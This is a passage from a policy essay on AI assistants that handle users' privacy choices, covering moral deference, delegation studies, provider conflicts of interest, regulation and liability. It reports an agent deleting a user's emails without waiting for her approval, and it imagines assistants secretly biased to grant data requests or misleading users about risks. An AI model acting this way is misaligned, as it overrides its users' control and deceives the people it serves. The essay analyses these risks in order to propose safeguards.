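People can also become attached to an assistant that talks like a friend, and Gabriel and colleagues worry that this could lead them to share more private data than they otherwise would. This is unlikely with a program that only manages cookies but more of a risk when a companion chatbot also handles its user's privacy choices.

Some of this dependence is avoidable. Websites could be required to show a short, readable request to people who make their own privacy choices, and to give them the same service whatever they choose. Users could export their preferences in a format that other assistants can read, so that they could switch without starting again. These measures would keep it possible to refuse to delegate, though they would not preserve people's skill at making privacy choices themselves.

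### Moral judgement in new cases

In the replies so far, the assistant's work is mostly clerical. The user supplies the values, and the software looks up what follows from them. This is accurate for some requests. For example, Jonas believes he should not share his friends' data unless they agree. When a messaging app asks for his whole contact list, the assistant only has to check that the list contains other people's details and that they have not agreed.

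Suppose Jonas's friend Nadia goes missing on a mountain walk, and a rescue team asks for the photos and messages she sent him that morning. She has not agreed to this, and no one can ask her. Read literally, his principle requires a refusal, but he holds it for his friends' sake, and refusing here would work against one of them. If the request came from Nadia's parents, whom she stopped speaking to years ago, the answer would be far less obvious. His profile doesn't settle either case. Someone has to make a moral judgement about what the principle is for and when to make an exception.

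Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, conclude that moral judgement requires an emotional sensitivity that computers lack. In their example, Geoff grew up eating mussels and sees nothing wrong with it. On a remote beach, he finds animals of an unknown species that look like mussels. A computer that goes by resemblance would treat them as mussels, but Geoff ought to stay open to unexpected facts, such as the animals talking to him as he lowers them into the pot.

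Part of this argument is out of date, because it was about programs with parameters fixed in advance, and today's language models can respond to details that no designer listed. But an assistant's better judgement is still not Jonas's own, and the more skilfully it handles the request about Nadia, the more moral thinking it does for him.

Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word. Trusting a mechanic about the brakes is normal, but many philosophers find it more troubling if a person gives up meat only because a friend said eating it was wrong. Even if the friend is right, the person does not understand why and may be unable to work out whether to wear leather shoes.

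Some people also defend deference. Giubilini and Savulescu cite Peter Singer's argument that someone is more likely to reach a sound view on eating meat if they have studied how farm animals live, what they can feel and how diet affects health. If some people are better placed to answer moral questions, a person who ignores them seems more stubborn than independent.

An assistant with a moral profile is an unusual case because the values come from the user. Jonas defers to it only about facts when it checks who appears in a contact list. But when it decides whether his principle covers a missing friend, he is relying on its moral judgment, even though that judgment starts from his own answers.

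Lara and Deckers also argue that leaving moral decisions to machines would stop moral progress. A system built in the nineteenth century might still be applying that century's views on slavery and the role of women. They are objecting to a machine that imposes its designer's morality on everyone, which an assistant following a personal profile would not do. But such an assistant could still stop an individual's moral progress. A father who saw no harm in posting pictures of his children as babies may change his mind when one of them complains. If an assistant handles both the posting and the complaints, he may never have to think about it.

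### Advising without deciding

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor" that leaves the decision to its user. The user states moral criteria, or answers questions from which the advisor works them out. The advisor then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they meet the criteria. Someone who cares about animal welfare would get a list of suitable restaurants, and Jonas could get a list of messaging apps that work without his friends' phone numbers. Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the advisor would increase people's moral autonomy by helping them live by their own principles. They would also build in a few limits so that it would not help anyone plan a theft.

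Sometimes the advice would be unwelcome, and they count this as an advantage. Suppose a user tells the advisor to maximise the good they do, and it recommends giving half their income to charity. The user might decide to give a third, or conclude that they do not believe in maximising the good after all. Either way, the user has compared a principle with its consequences and adjusted one to fit the other, which philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium. This benefit depends on the user seeing the advice before anything happens, which they would not do if the software made the donation itself.

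According to an article in the science magazine Nautilus, critics of advisors like this one say that they apply a person's values without improving the person's judgement. Lara and Deckers prefer a "Socratic assistant" that would help people think through moral problems in conversation. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could improve people's morality better than human teaching only if it strengthened their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves. Nautilus reports that nobody has developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies have approached Lara about it. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a later paper that builds an advisor from several language models, describes the move from machines that decide to machines that advise as a significant change in the field.

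If an assistant only advises on privacy choices, the user still makes the moral judgements, learns from unfamiliar cases and gives any consent personally, which also avoids most of the legal difficulties. EXOSOUL's published plan takes roughly this approach.

One drawback is the time it takes. A Socratic conversation about the missing friend would be worthwhile if there were time, but few users would want one about every cookie banner. Another drawback is that people may follow advice without thinking (automation bias). A user who always accepts the advice has in effect delegated the decision. The evidence on this is mixed. Users in the Carnegie Mellon field test rejected about a fifth of the recommendations, whereas participants who disagreed with the model in Groschupp and colleagues' study switched to its answer about half the time.

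The case for advice is therefore strongest when a request is unusual or affects other people. If someone asked for a friend's messages, for example, the assistant could point out which of the user's principles might apply, and perhaps ask why the user holds them.

### The festival study

In the summer of 2018, Nissen, Neumann and colleagues used an arcade-style machine called Trustball to ask visitors at the Edinburgh International Festival how much control they wanted to keep over privacy choices (*Should I Agree?*, 2019). Each player read three of six imaginary requests for data and chose who should decide on each one: themselves, a friend, an expert, the majority of users, or an AI that had learned their preferences.

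The researchers kept only the 565 of 1,749 recorded plays in which people had taken long enough to read the requests. In about half of the answers (50.4%), players handed the decision to someone else. The share was highest (61%) for a game requesting access to the player's music playlists, and lowest (37%) for an online holiday survey requesting their entire browser history. In most answers, players also kept control of the request closest to Jonas's concerns, which was for a chat app required by their boss to access every contact in their address book.

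Players who delegated preferred friends for music, browsing and social media, and experts for location, contacts and health records. AI and the majority of users were the least popular delegates throughout, and nobody picked either for all three requests. In a follow-up questionnaire with 44 people, some said they would want to know who had programmed the AI, whose data it had learned from and whether it worked.

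Players who wanted control did not necessarily use it carefully. Before the game began, players had to agree or disagree with 243 words of terms, which take more than a minute to read. Half answered within about six and a half seconds. Some players in pairs started to read, but their companions told them to "just click agree" and then teased them when the screen showed how little time they had taken. Players who kept at least two of the three decisions spent somewhat longer on the terms on average, but still far too little time to read them.

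The results fit the scaffolded account of autonomy fairly well. People wanted different kinds of help with different questions, and 93% of questionnaire respondents had at least sometimes advised someone else about terms and conditions. Nissen and colleagues suggest that people who delegate to someone they trust still feel in control, because they expect an answer they can accept.

The festival visitors were playing a game with nothing at stake, and the low score for AI dates from before most people had used a chatbot. Xu and Li's more recent storyboard survey found considerable interest in automated tools, but it did not offer respondents a friend or an expert as an alternative.

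### Less effort and more approval

The focus groups by Xu and colleagues show in more detail what conditions people attach to delegation. One group consisted of 11 experts, mostly legal scholars. The other four had 26 potential users in total, all recruited through the law faculty of a Dutch university. Everyone discussed an imaginary assistant called TamagotchIA, which would learn from both what users told it and what they did.

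Participants liked the idea of saving time, and they thought setting up the assistant would be worth the time. They expected it to make finer distinctions than they could and to resist manipulation. Most wanted it to rely mainly on users' stated preferences, and some found it intrusive for the assistant to learn from their behaviour. A few doubted that they needed an assistant, because pop-ups annoyed them but had never harmed them as far as they knew.

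The users also said the assistant should not make decisions without their approval. Applying this literally would remove most of the benefit, because the user saves no time if approving the assistant's answer takes as long as answering the banner.

The participants may not have noticed the conflict, because the assistant was hypothetical and never interrupted them. They may also have meant something less demanding, such as approving a rule like "refuse advertising cookies everywhere", which covers hundreds of decisions at once. If the assistant sorted each month's banners into ten groups and the user spent ten seconds approving each group, this would take 20 minutes a year instead of the hour or so that banners take now. The assistant could refuse cookies immediately, but wait for an answer before accepting anything the user had not already agreed to.

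Some waiting may be useful. Xu and colleagues argue that an assistant that removed all friction would leave people little time or space to reflect on what they want. They also point out that consent is only one of six legal grounds for using data under the GDPR. An assistant cannot stop processing that a firm may lawfully do on other grounds, so users may have less control than their refusals suggest.

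### Reports, overrides, stop controls and re-asking

Users in the focus groups wanted regular reports on what the assistant had decided, why, and who had received which data as a result. They also expected it to explain why it had treated two companies with similar privacy statements differently. Such reports address the worry that the assistant could restrict users' choices without their noticing, but only if people read them. Users would probably ignore a full list of a thousand decisions.

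A short sample could still be informative. If 7% of an assistant's grants are wrong, as in the data from Wu and colleagues, the chance that a random sample of n grants contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.93ⁿ

The chance that a sample includes at least one mistake is 52% for ten grants and 89% for thirty. A user who checked ten a month would probably find a mistake within a few months, if they could recognise one. They would probably find it sooner if the report began with the decisions the assistant was least sure about.

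Participants also wanted to be able to override the assistant's decisions. Granting a permission is harder to undo than refusing one, so an override protects users best if the assistant waits or asks the user before granting a risky permission.

The users also asked for a "kill switch", meaning that the assistant should get websites and apps to delete their data. In earlier writing about AI, a kill switch is a way for people to stop the AI. Both are useful, but they should be separate controls, because someone who has lost faith in the assistant may not want to rely on it to send the deletion requests. Stopping the assistant should also leave the user with a list of the permissions it has granted, so that the user can revoke any that would otherwise remain in force.

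Finally, Xu and colleagues recommend that assistants periodically encourage users to reconsider whether their assistant's decisions match what they really want. This is the most direct remedy for a profile that has stopped updating. Gabriel and colleagues likewise doubt that users can consent to everything an assistant later does by accepting terms on the first day, and call for research into how to renew consent without overburdening people.

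An assistant that re-asks questions has to allow for people's inconsistency. If Lena gives her usual answer to a difficult question 86% of the time, like some of the participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, she has a 14% chance of contradicting it on any given day without having changed her mind. An assistant that updated her profile after every contradiction would record her passing moods. If it waited for two independent contradictions in a row, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 2%. It could also show her both answers and ask which one she stands by, which would restore an opportunity for reflection that delegation had otherwise removed.

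## Whose interests the assistant serves

To keep Lena's running routes from advertisers, an assistant needs data showing that she runs, which apps she uses and what she considers sensitive. If it has a moral profile of her, it also has a record of how she weighs her own interests against other people's. Advertisers would pay for this information, and the assistant's provider may hold all of it.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that software with access to several accounts can infer things its user never disclosed, such as money trouble, cognitive decline or immigration status. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that Google and Meta, two of the large firms building assistants, make their money from advertising. Such a provider could use the profile to target advertisements.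 It could also make the assistant more likely to grant requests from the provider's own services and partners, even if the profile never left the user's phone.

### What AI products let users refuse

In October 2026, seven researchers at five American universities checked which privacy choices AI companies offer their users. They published the audit as *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers, Sebastian Zimmeck, is also an author of the draft standard for Global Privacy Control (Rijo, *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, 2026).

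The researchers started with 22 companies, chosen from rankings of the largest technology firms, the most valuable AI firms and the most popular chatbots. Eighteen of these offered the public a total of 30 AI assistants or agent-building tools. The researchers collected the privacy policies, help pages and developer documents for each product and listed every setting or action that limits what the company or its AI may do.

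| What users can refuse | Products that document a way to do it |
|---|---|
| Sale or sharing of their data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Use of their data for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Review of their data by people working for the company | 6 of 30 |

These are general AI products, not dedicated privacy assistants, but many people would probably get a privacy assistant from the same companies. A missing opt-out does not prove that a company sells data, since a company that does not sell data has less reason to offer one. The researchers did not test whether the documented controls work. They worked from the United States and may have missed settings that appear only after logging in.

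Users would struggle to learn much more from the documents, which state the default for only 40% of the settings and actions. "Temporary" chats also last longer than the name suggests. Perplexity keeps them for 24 hours, Google's Gemini for 72 hours and Anthropic's Claude for 30 days.

The audit also covered the protocols, or shared technical rules, that agents use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to one another. Neither has a field for a privacy preference. Suppose Lena refuses marketing and asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant passes her name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent. Her refusal may get no further than the first agent, the only one she knows about. A browser, by contrast, can attach an opt-out signal to every request it sends.

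Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that carry a preference in a general-purpose field of the two protocols. In several, the user got the same answer or itinerary while the system kept less data. In one, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped recording the agent's visits, but the AI provider's record of which sites it had visited was basically unchanged. Adding a privacy field would therefore achieve little unless AI providers had to obey it too.

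### Moves and countermoves

Pasquale and Carter expect firms that want users' data to respond to any gain users make. In the contest they imagine, the short interview about privacy preferences comes halfway through, after courts have stopped enforcing terms that nobody could be expected to read.

| Users and their supporters | Firms that want data |
|---|---|
| 1. Users rely on what they know about their rights. | 2. Firms withhold the service unless users accept long terms. |
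| 3. Courts or lawmakers stop treating unread terms as binding. | 4. Firms ask for the same permissions briefly and clearly. |
| 5. Users give an interview to an assistant, which judges each request. | 6. Firms build and promote assistants that favour them. |
| 7. Users reject biased assistants, and governments regulate them. | 8. Firms buy permissions for small sums. |
| 9. Governments set a minimum price for data. | 10. Firms hire experts to argue that the data earned little. |

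At step 6, firms could act together through a trade association. They could pay for marketing, and app store owners could rank strict assistants below lenient ones. A lenient assistant might play down the risks when it explains a request, or collect data by falsely claiming to need it for the explanation.

A provider could also bias the assistant just by lowering the threshold for granting a request, for example from the 95% in the earlier example to 80%, without changing anything the user sees. The assistant would then be wrong to grant almost one in five of the requests just above the new threshold.

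Nobody has yet shown that firms promote lenient privacy assistants, but other intermediaries have had similar conflicts of interest. Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Honey, a shopping app, promised to find its users discount codes but applied worse ones that earned it a payment. Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, lenders paid brokers more for steering borrowers towards loans with higher interest rates. People may also misjudge whose interests an intermediary serves. In a survey of American home buyers from 1979 and 1980, 72% wrongly believed that a broker working for the seller represented them.

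Even a loyal assistant could struggle with step 8. Pasquale and Carter give the example of a bank that offers a small discount to customers who let its app track what they do in other apps. Accepting may make sense for each customer, but once enough have accepted, what the bank learns about its customers can be worth far more than the discounts cost it.

An assistant could reduce this problem by comparing each new request with the data the firm already has. Lena might accept €1 for her location, €1 for her heart rate and €1 for her shopping history, but refuse €3 for a combination that could reveal a pregnancy. This would not stop the bank from profiting when a million other customers accept.

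### Testing the remedies

Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments license assistants whose makers can show that the assistants are transparent and unbiased. Licensing could keep the worst products out of app stores, but the regulator would have to test how an assistant makes decisions, because its description would not reveal a small change in a threshold. An expensive test might also exclude charities and small firms while large platforms passed easily.

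Another suggestion, from the European Law Institute, is to make providers disclose conflicts of interest before anyone uses their assistant. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read the disclosures, and people who want software to read for them are especially unlikely to. Van Loo adds that a disclosure can increase trust when it shouldn't, because readers who don't know that the law required it take it as a sign of honesty.

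To address cheap concessions, Pasquale and Carter propose that firms pay people at least 66% of the value of their data, either in advance or as royalties. They offer the figure as a starting point. The amount people receive would depend almost entirely on how much revenue the regulator attributes to their data. Suppose the bank pays a million customers €5 each, then earns €24 million from services that use their data. If the data accounts for all of this revenue, the rule raises the payment to €15.84 each. If the bank's experts persuade the regulator that the data accounts for only a quarter of it, the payment falls to €3.96, less than the bank had offered voluntarily.

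Higher payments would also give people more reason to share their data, and the money would go to whoever agreed to the deal. If Jonas sold his contact list, Nadia would receive nothing, even though her phone number was on it. A minimum price would make the exchange fairer for people who want to sell, but it would be a poor way to protect privacy.

### Who could provide the assistant

The contest would go differently depending on who runs the assistant.

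| Provider | Incentive | Reach | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | often earns money from advertising or its own sales | very wide | regulators, and users who can afford to leave |
| Paid service | needs to keep subscribers, but could also take commissions | people willing to pay | its contract, and users who cancel |
| Consumer group | depends on its reputation for independence | small without a platform's help | members and funders |
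| Public body | serves public policy, but may want the data itself | potentially everyone | courts, auditors and elections |

Platforms are in the best technical position to provide these assistants, but they also have the worst conflict of interest. A company that runs a phone's operating system can change the settings of every app, and Privacy International warns that it could reserve this access for its own assistant. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar observe in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft want to build the leading agents or steer their competitors' agents.

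A provider that charges a subscription does not need advertising revenue but can still be tempted by it. Most users cannot tell whether an assistant is doing its job well, so a provider could collect fees from them while also taking commissions from requesters. Van Loo also notes that when incumbents make it expensive for an assistant to get the data it needs, its provider may be unable to survive on subscriptions alone.

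Pasquale and Carter would prefer trusted groups to provide these assistants, such as Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products and is funded by subscribers and foundations. Such a group might struggle to maintain software for every phone and website. It could instead test other providers' assistants, for example by submitting identical requests in the names of firms that do and don't pay the provider. This would cost less than building an assistant, and the results would help people who would never install the group's own software.

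Public bodies can offer tools that firms have little reason to build. In 2011, the US consumer finance regulator launched an online calculator showing the mortgage rates that similar borrowers had obtained. The companies that ran commercial calculators sold mortgages or earned commissions, and according to Van Loo none offered the same comparison. Government-run exchanges also help about 21 million Americans buy health insurance. But a privacy assistant would hold more intimate information than a mortgage calculator. Tax offices, police forces and immigration authorities also request personal data, so a public assistant would need legal protection from the rest of the government.

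### Local processing, open code and duties of loyalty

If the assistant runs on the user's device, its provider does not need a copy of the profile. The user, or an expert acting for them, can also check what data the device has kept. Kochar and colleagues contrast this with an agent that runs overnight on a company's servers, where the user has to trust the company's statement that it deleted the data.

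Privacy International wants as much local processing as possible, but expects some tasks to need more computing power than a phone has. Companies may also move data to their servers so that an assistant works across several devices. Amazon processes all requests to its Alexa+ assistant on its servers. Simple privacy decisions need much less computing power than a long conversation, so an assistant could keep the user's profile on the phone and send only the text of a difficult request to a server, without the user's name.

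Local processing does not prevent leniency, because the assistant can make biased decisions without sending the profile anywhere. Publishing the code would help, because outsiders could find a rule that favours the provider's partners and check that an update had not changed the rules. But if a language model makes the decisions, people cannot tell from reading its code and parameters why it prefers one answer, so testers still have to compare its decisions.

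Open code doesn't guarantee safety either. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent released without security safeguards. In February 2026, a user asked it to recommend emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox without waiting. A privacy assistant that changed permissions without approval could likewise share data that its user was only considering sharing.

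A legal duty of loyalty would address the provider's conduct directly. Lawyers owe such a duty to their clients, and a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets breaches it even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a similar duty on the companies that develop and run agents, especially in health care and finance. They would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
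- not steer users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests;
- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The third obligation would stop a provider from turning a privacy profile into an advertising profile. The second would make deliberate leniency illegal, but it would be hard to prove because users rarely see which options an agent passed over. Their losses are also usually too small for a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, so that enforcement doesn't depend on private lawsuits.

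An assistant's duty to its user does not protect other people, such as a friend whose photo an opportunist user wants to share. Protecting the friend would require a separate duty.

### Blocking the assistant or charging its user

Requesters can also try to keep assistants out. Van Loo reports that Amazon used legal threats and technical barriers against shopping agents from OpenAI and Perplexity. Facebook won a lawsuit under a US anti-hacking law against Power Ventures, whose app let people manage several social media accounts in one place. Car rental companies refused access to AutoSlash, which rebooked customers' cars when prices fell. These tools had other purposes, but a privacy assistant that logs in to an account to change settings needs the same kind of access, unlike a browser that only sends an opt-out signal.

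Companies often cite security to justify blocking AI assistants. Van Loo suspects that this is frequently a pretext, because the same companies give many other businesses access. Prompt injection is a real risk, but limiting an assistant's access to one task would reduce that risk without blocking the assistant entirely.

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would require covered platforms to give authorised agents access "on the same terms as a user". In return, agents would have to act in their users' best interests, and the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Combining access with loyalty is sensible because opening every account to disloyal assistants could leave users worse off.

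At present an agent usually signs in with its user's credentials, so a website cannot easily tell the agent from the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to identify themselves so that websites can check what each one may do. But a website could then recognise a strict privacy assistant and show its user worse offers. Agents should have to identify themselves only where the law forbids such discrimination.

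A firm that cannot block refusals to share data may charge users for refusing. California's privacy act forbids firms from punishing people who use their privacy rights, although it allows price differences that reflect the value of the data. Pasquale and Carter would go further and stop firms from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms, but that would not help people signing up for the first time.

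Prices also make the assistant's task harder. Marta might pay €2 a month to read one newspaper without tracking, but not €80 to do the same on 40 websites. An assistant cannot work out from a profile of yes-or-no answers which of the 40 are worth paying for. It would need a budget from her, or it would have to ask her.

### Services paid for by advertising

If millions of assistants refused tracking, websites that depend on targeted advertising would lose income. Some might close or start charging, which would hurt poorer users most. Users who refuse would also benefit from services funded by tracking other people. These are reasonable objections to automated refusal, even if the advertising industry has an interest in exaggerating the loss.

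How much a site loses depends on what its visitors want. Suppose it earns 1 cent from each visitor it can track and half a cent from each visitor who sees only advertisements matched to the page. For 1,000 visitors, its income would be:

| Who accepts tracking | Income | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, after a manipulative banner | €9.50 | – |
| 50%, if assistants follow preferences and half of visitors are willing | €7.50 | 21% |
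| 10%, if assistants follow preferences and few visitors are willing | €5.50 | 42% |
| Nobody, because assistants refuse everything | €5.00 | 47% |

The prices are invented, but the acceptance rates reflect research estimates of how many people willingly accept tracking, which range from a few per cent to more than half. If half are willing, an assistant that follows users' preferences costs the site less than half as much as one that refuses everything. The loss is larger if few are willing, but the site has a weak claim to income from consent that people didn't mean to give.

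Good services still need money. Subscriptions, public funding and advertising matched to a page's content could replace some of the revenue from tracking, though probably not all. The objection is therefore a good reason to let assistants accept tracking for users who don't mind it, and to avoid making total refusal the default for people who never chose it, but it doesn't justify making everyone else click through banners.

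### Who answers for a wrong grant

Suppose Lena's assistant gives an advertiser her location when she would have refused. The software cannot compensate her, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a user is bound only if the agent acted under valid authority. Who should be held responsible therefore depends largely on what Lena had authorised and what the advertiser did.

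| What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Lena clearly allowed this use and later regretted it | Lena, although she can still withdraw permission |
| The assistant ignored her instructions or guessed badly | the provider |
| The advertiser hid the purpose or tricked the assistant | the advertiser |

The second case is the hardest. Under American laws that recognise contracts made by software, Lena's agreement with the advertiser might stand despite the mistake. Pasquale and Carter think she might seek compensation from the developer, but the law on such claims is unsettled. A provider could reply that every assistant makes mistakes and that she accepted the risk. That defence is reasonable only if the provider had told her the error rate and the assistant had stayed within it. Otherwise the provider should pay, because it chose the threshold and can spread the cost of errors over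 all its users.

The advertiser should stop using the data once it learns of the mistake, no matter who pays, because it is usually the only party that can delete its copy. In Europe, the advertiser needs valid consent to keep the location data, and an assistant's error would not provide that consent.

Good records would settle many disputes. Tech Policy Press describes a European digital identity wallet that could certify an agent's permissions, such as spending up to €100 for its user. A similar certificate could show that Lena's assistant may allow audience measurement but not the sale of her location. The advertiser could check it before accepting the data and would have no excuse for ignoring it. If several agents pass the data along, each would also have to pass on the certificate, which today's protocols do not require.

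When losses are too small to sue over, a regulator has to act, as India's rules for consent managers allow. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) reports penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $27.7 million) for failing to take reasonable security measures, and up to 500 million rupees for many other breaches. The Data Protection Board can also suspend or cancel a manager's registration.

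Liability is different again when the data belongs to someone who never used the assistant. If Jonas's assistant wrongly shares his contact list with a messaging company, Nadia, whose number is on the list, can more easily complain to that company than to the assistant's provider. She has no contract with the provider and may not know it exists. Jonas's consent would not be a defence, because it never covered her.
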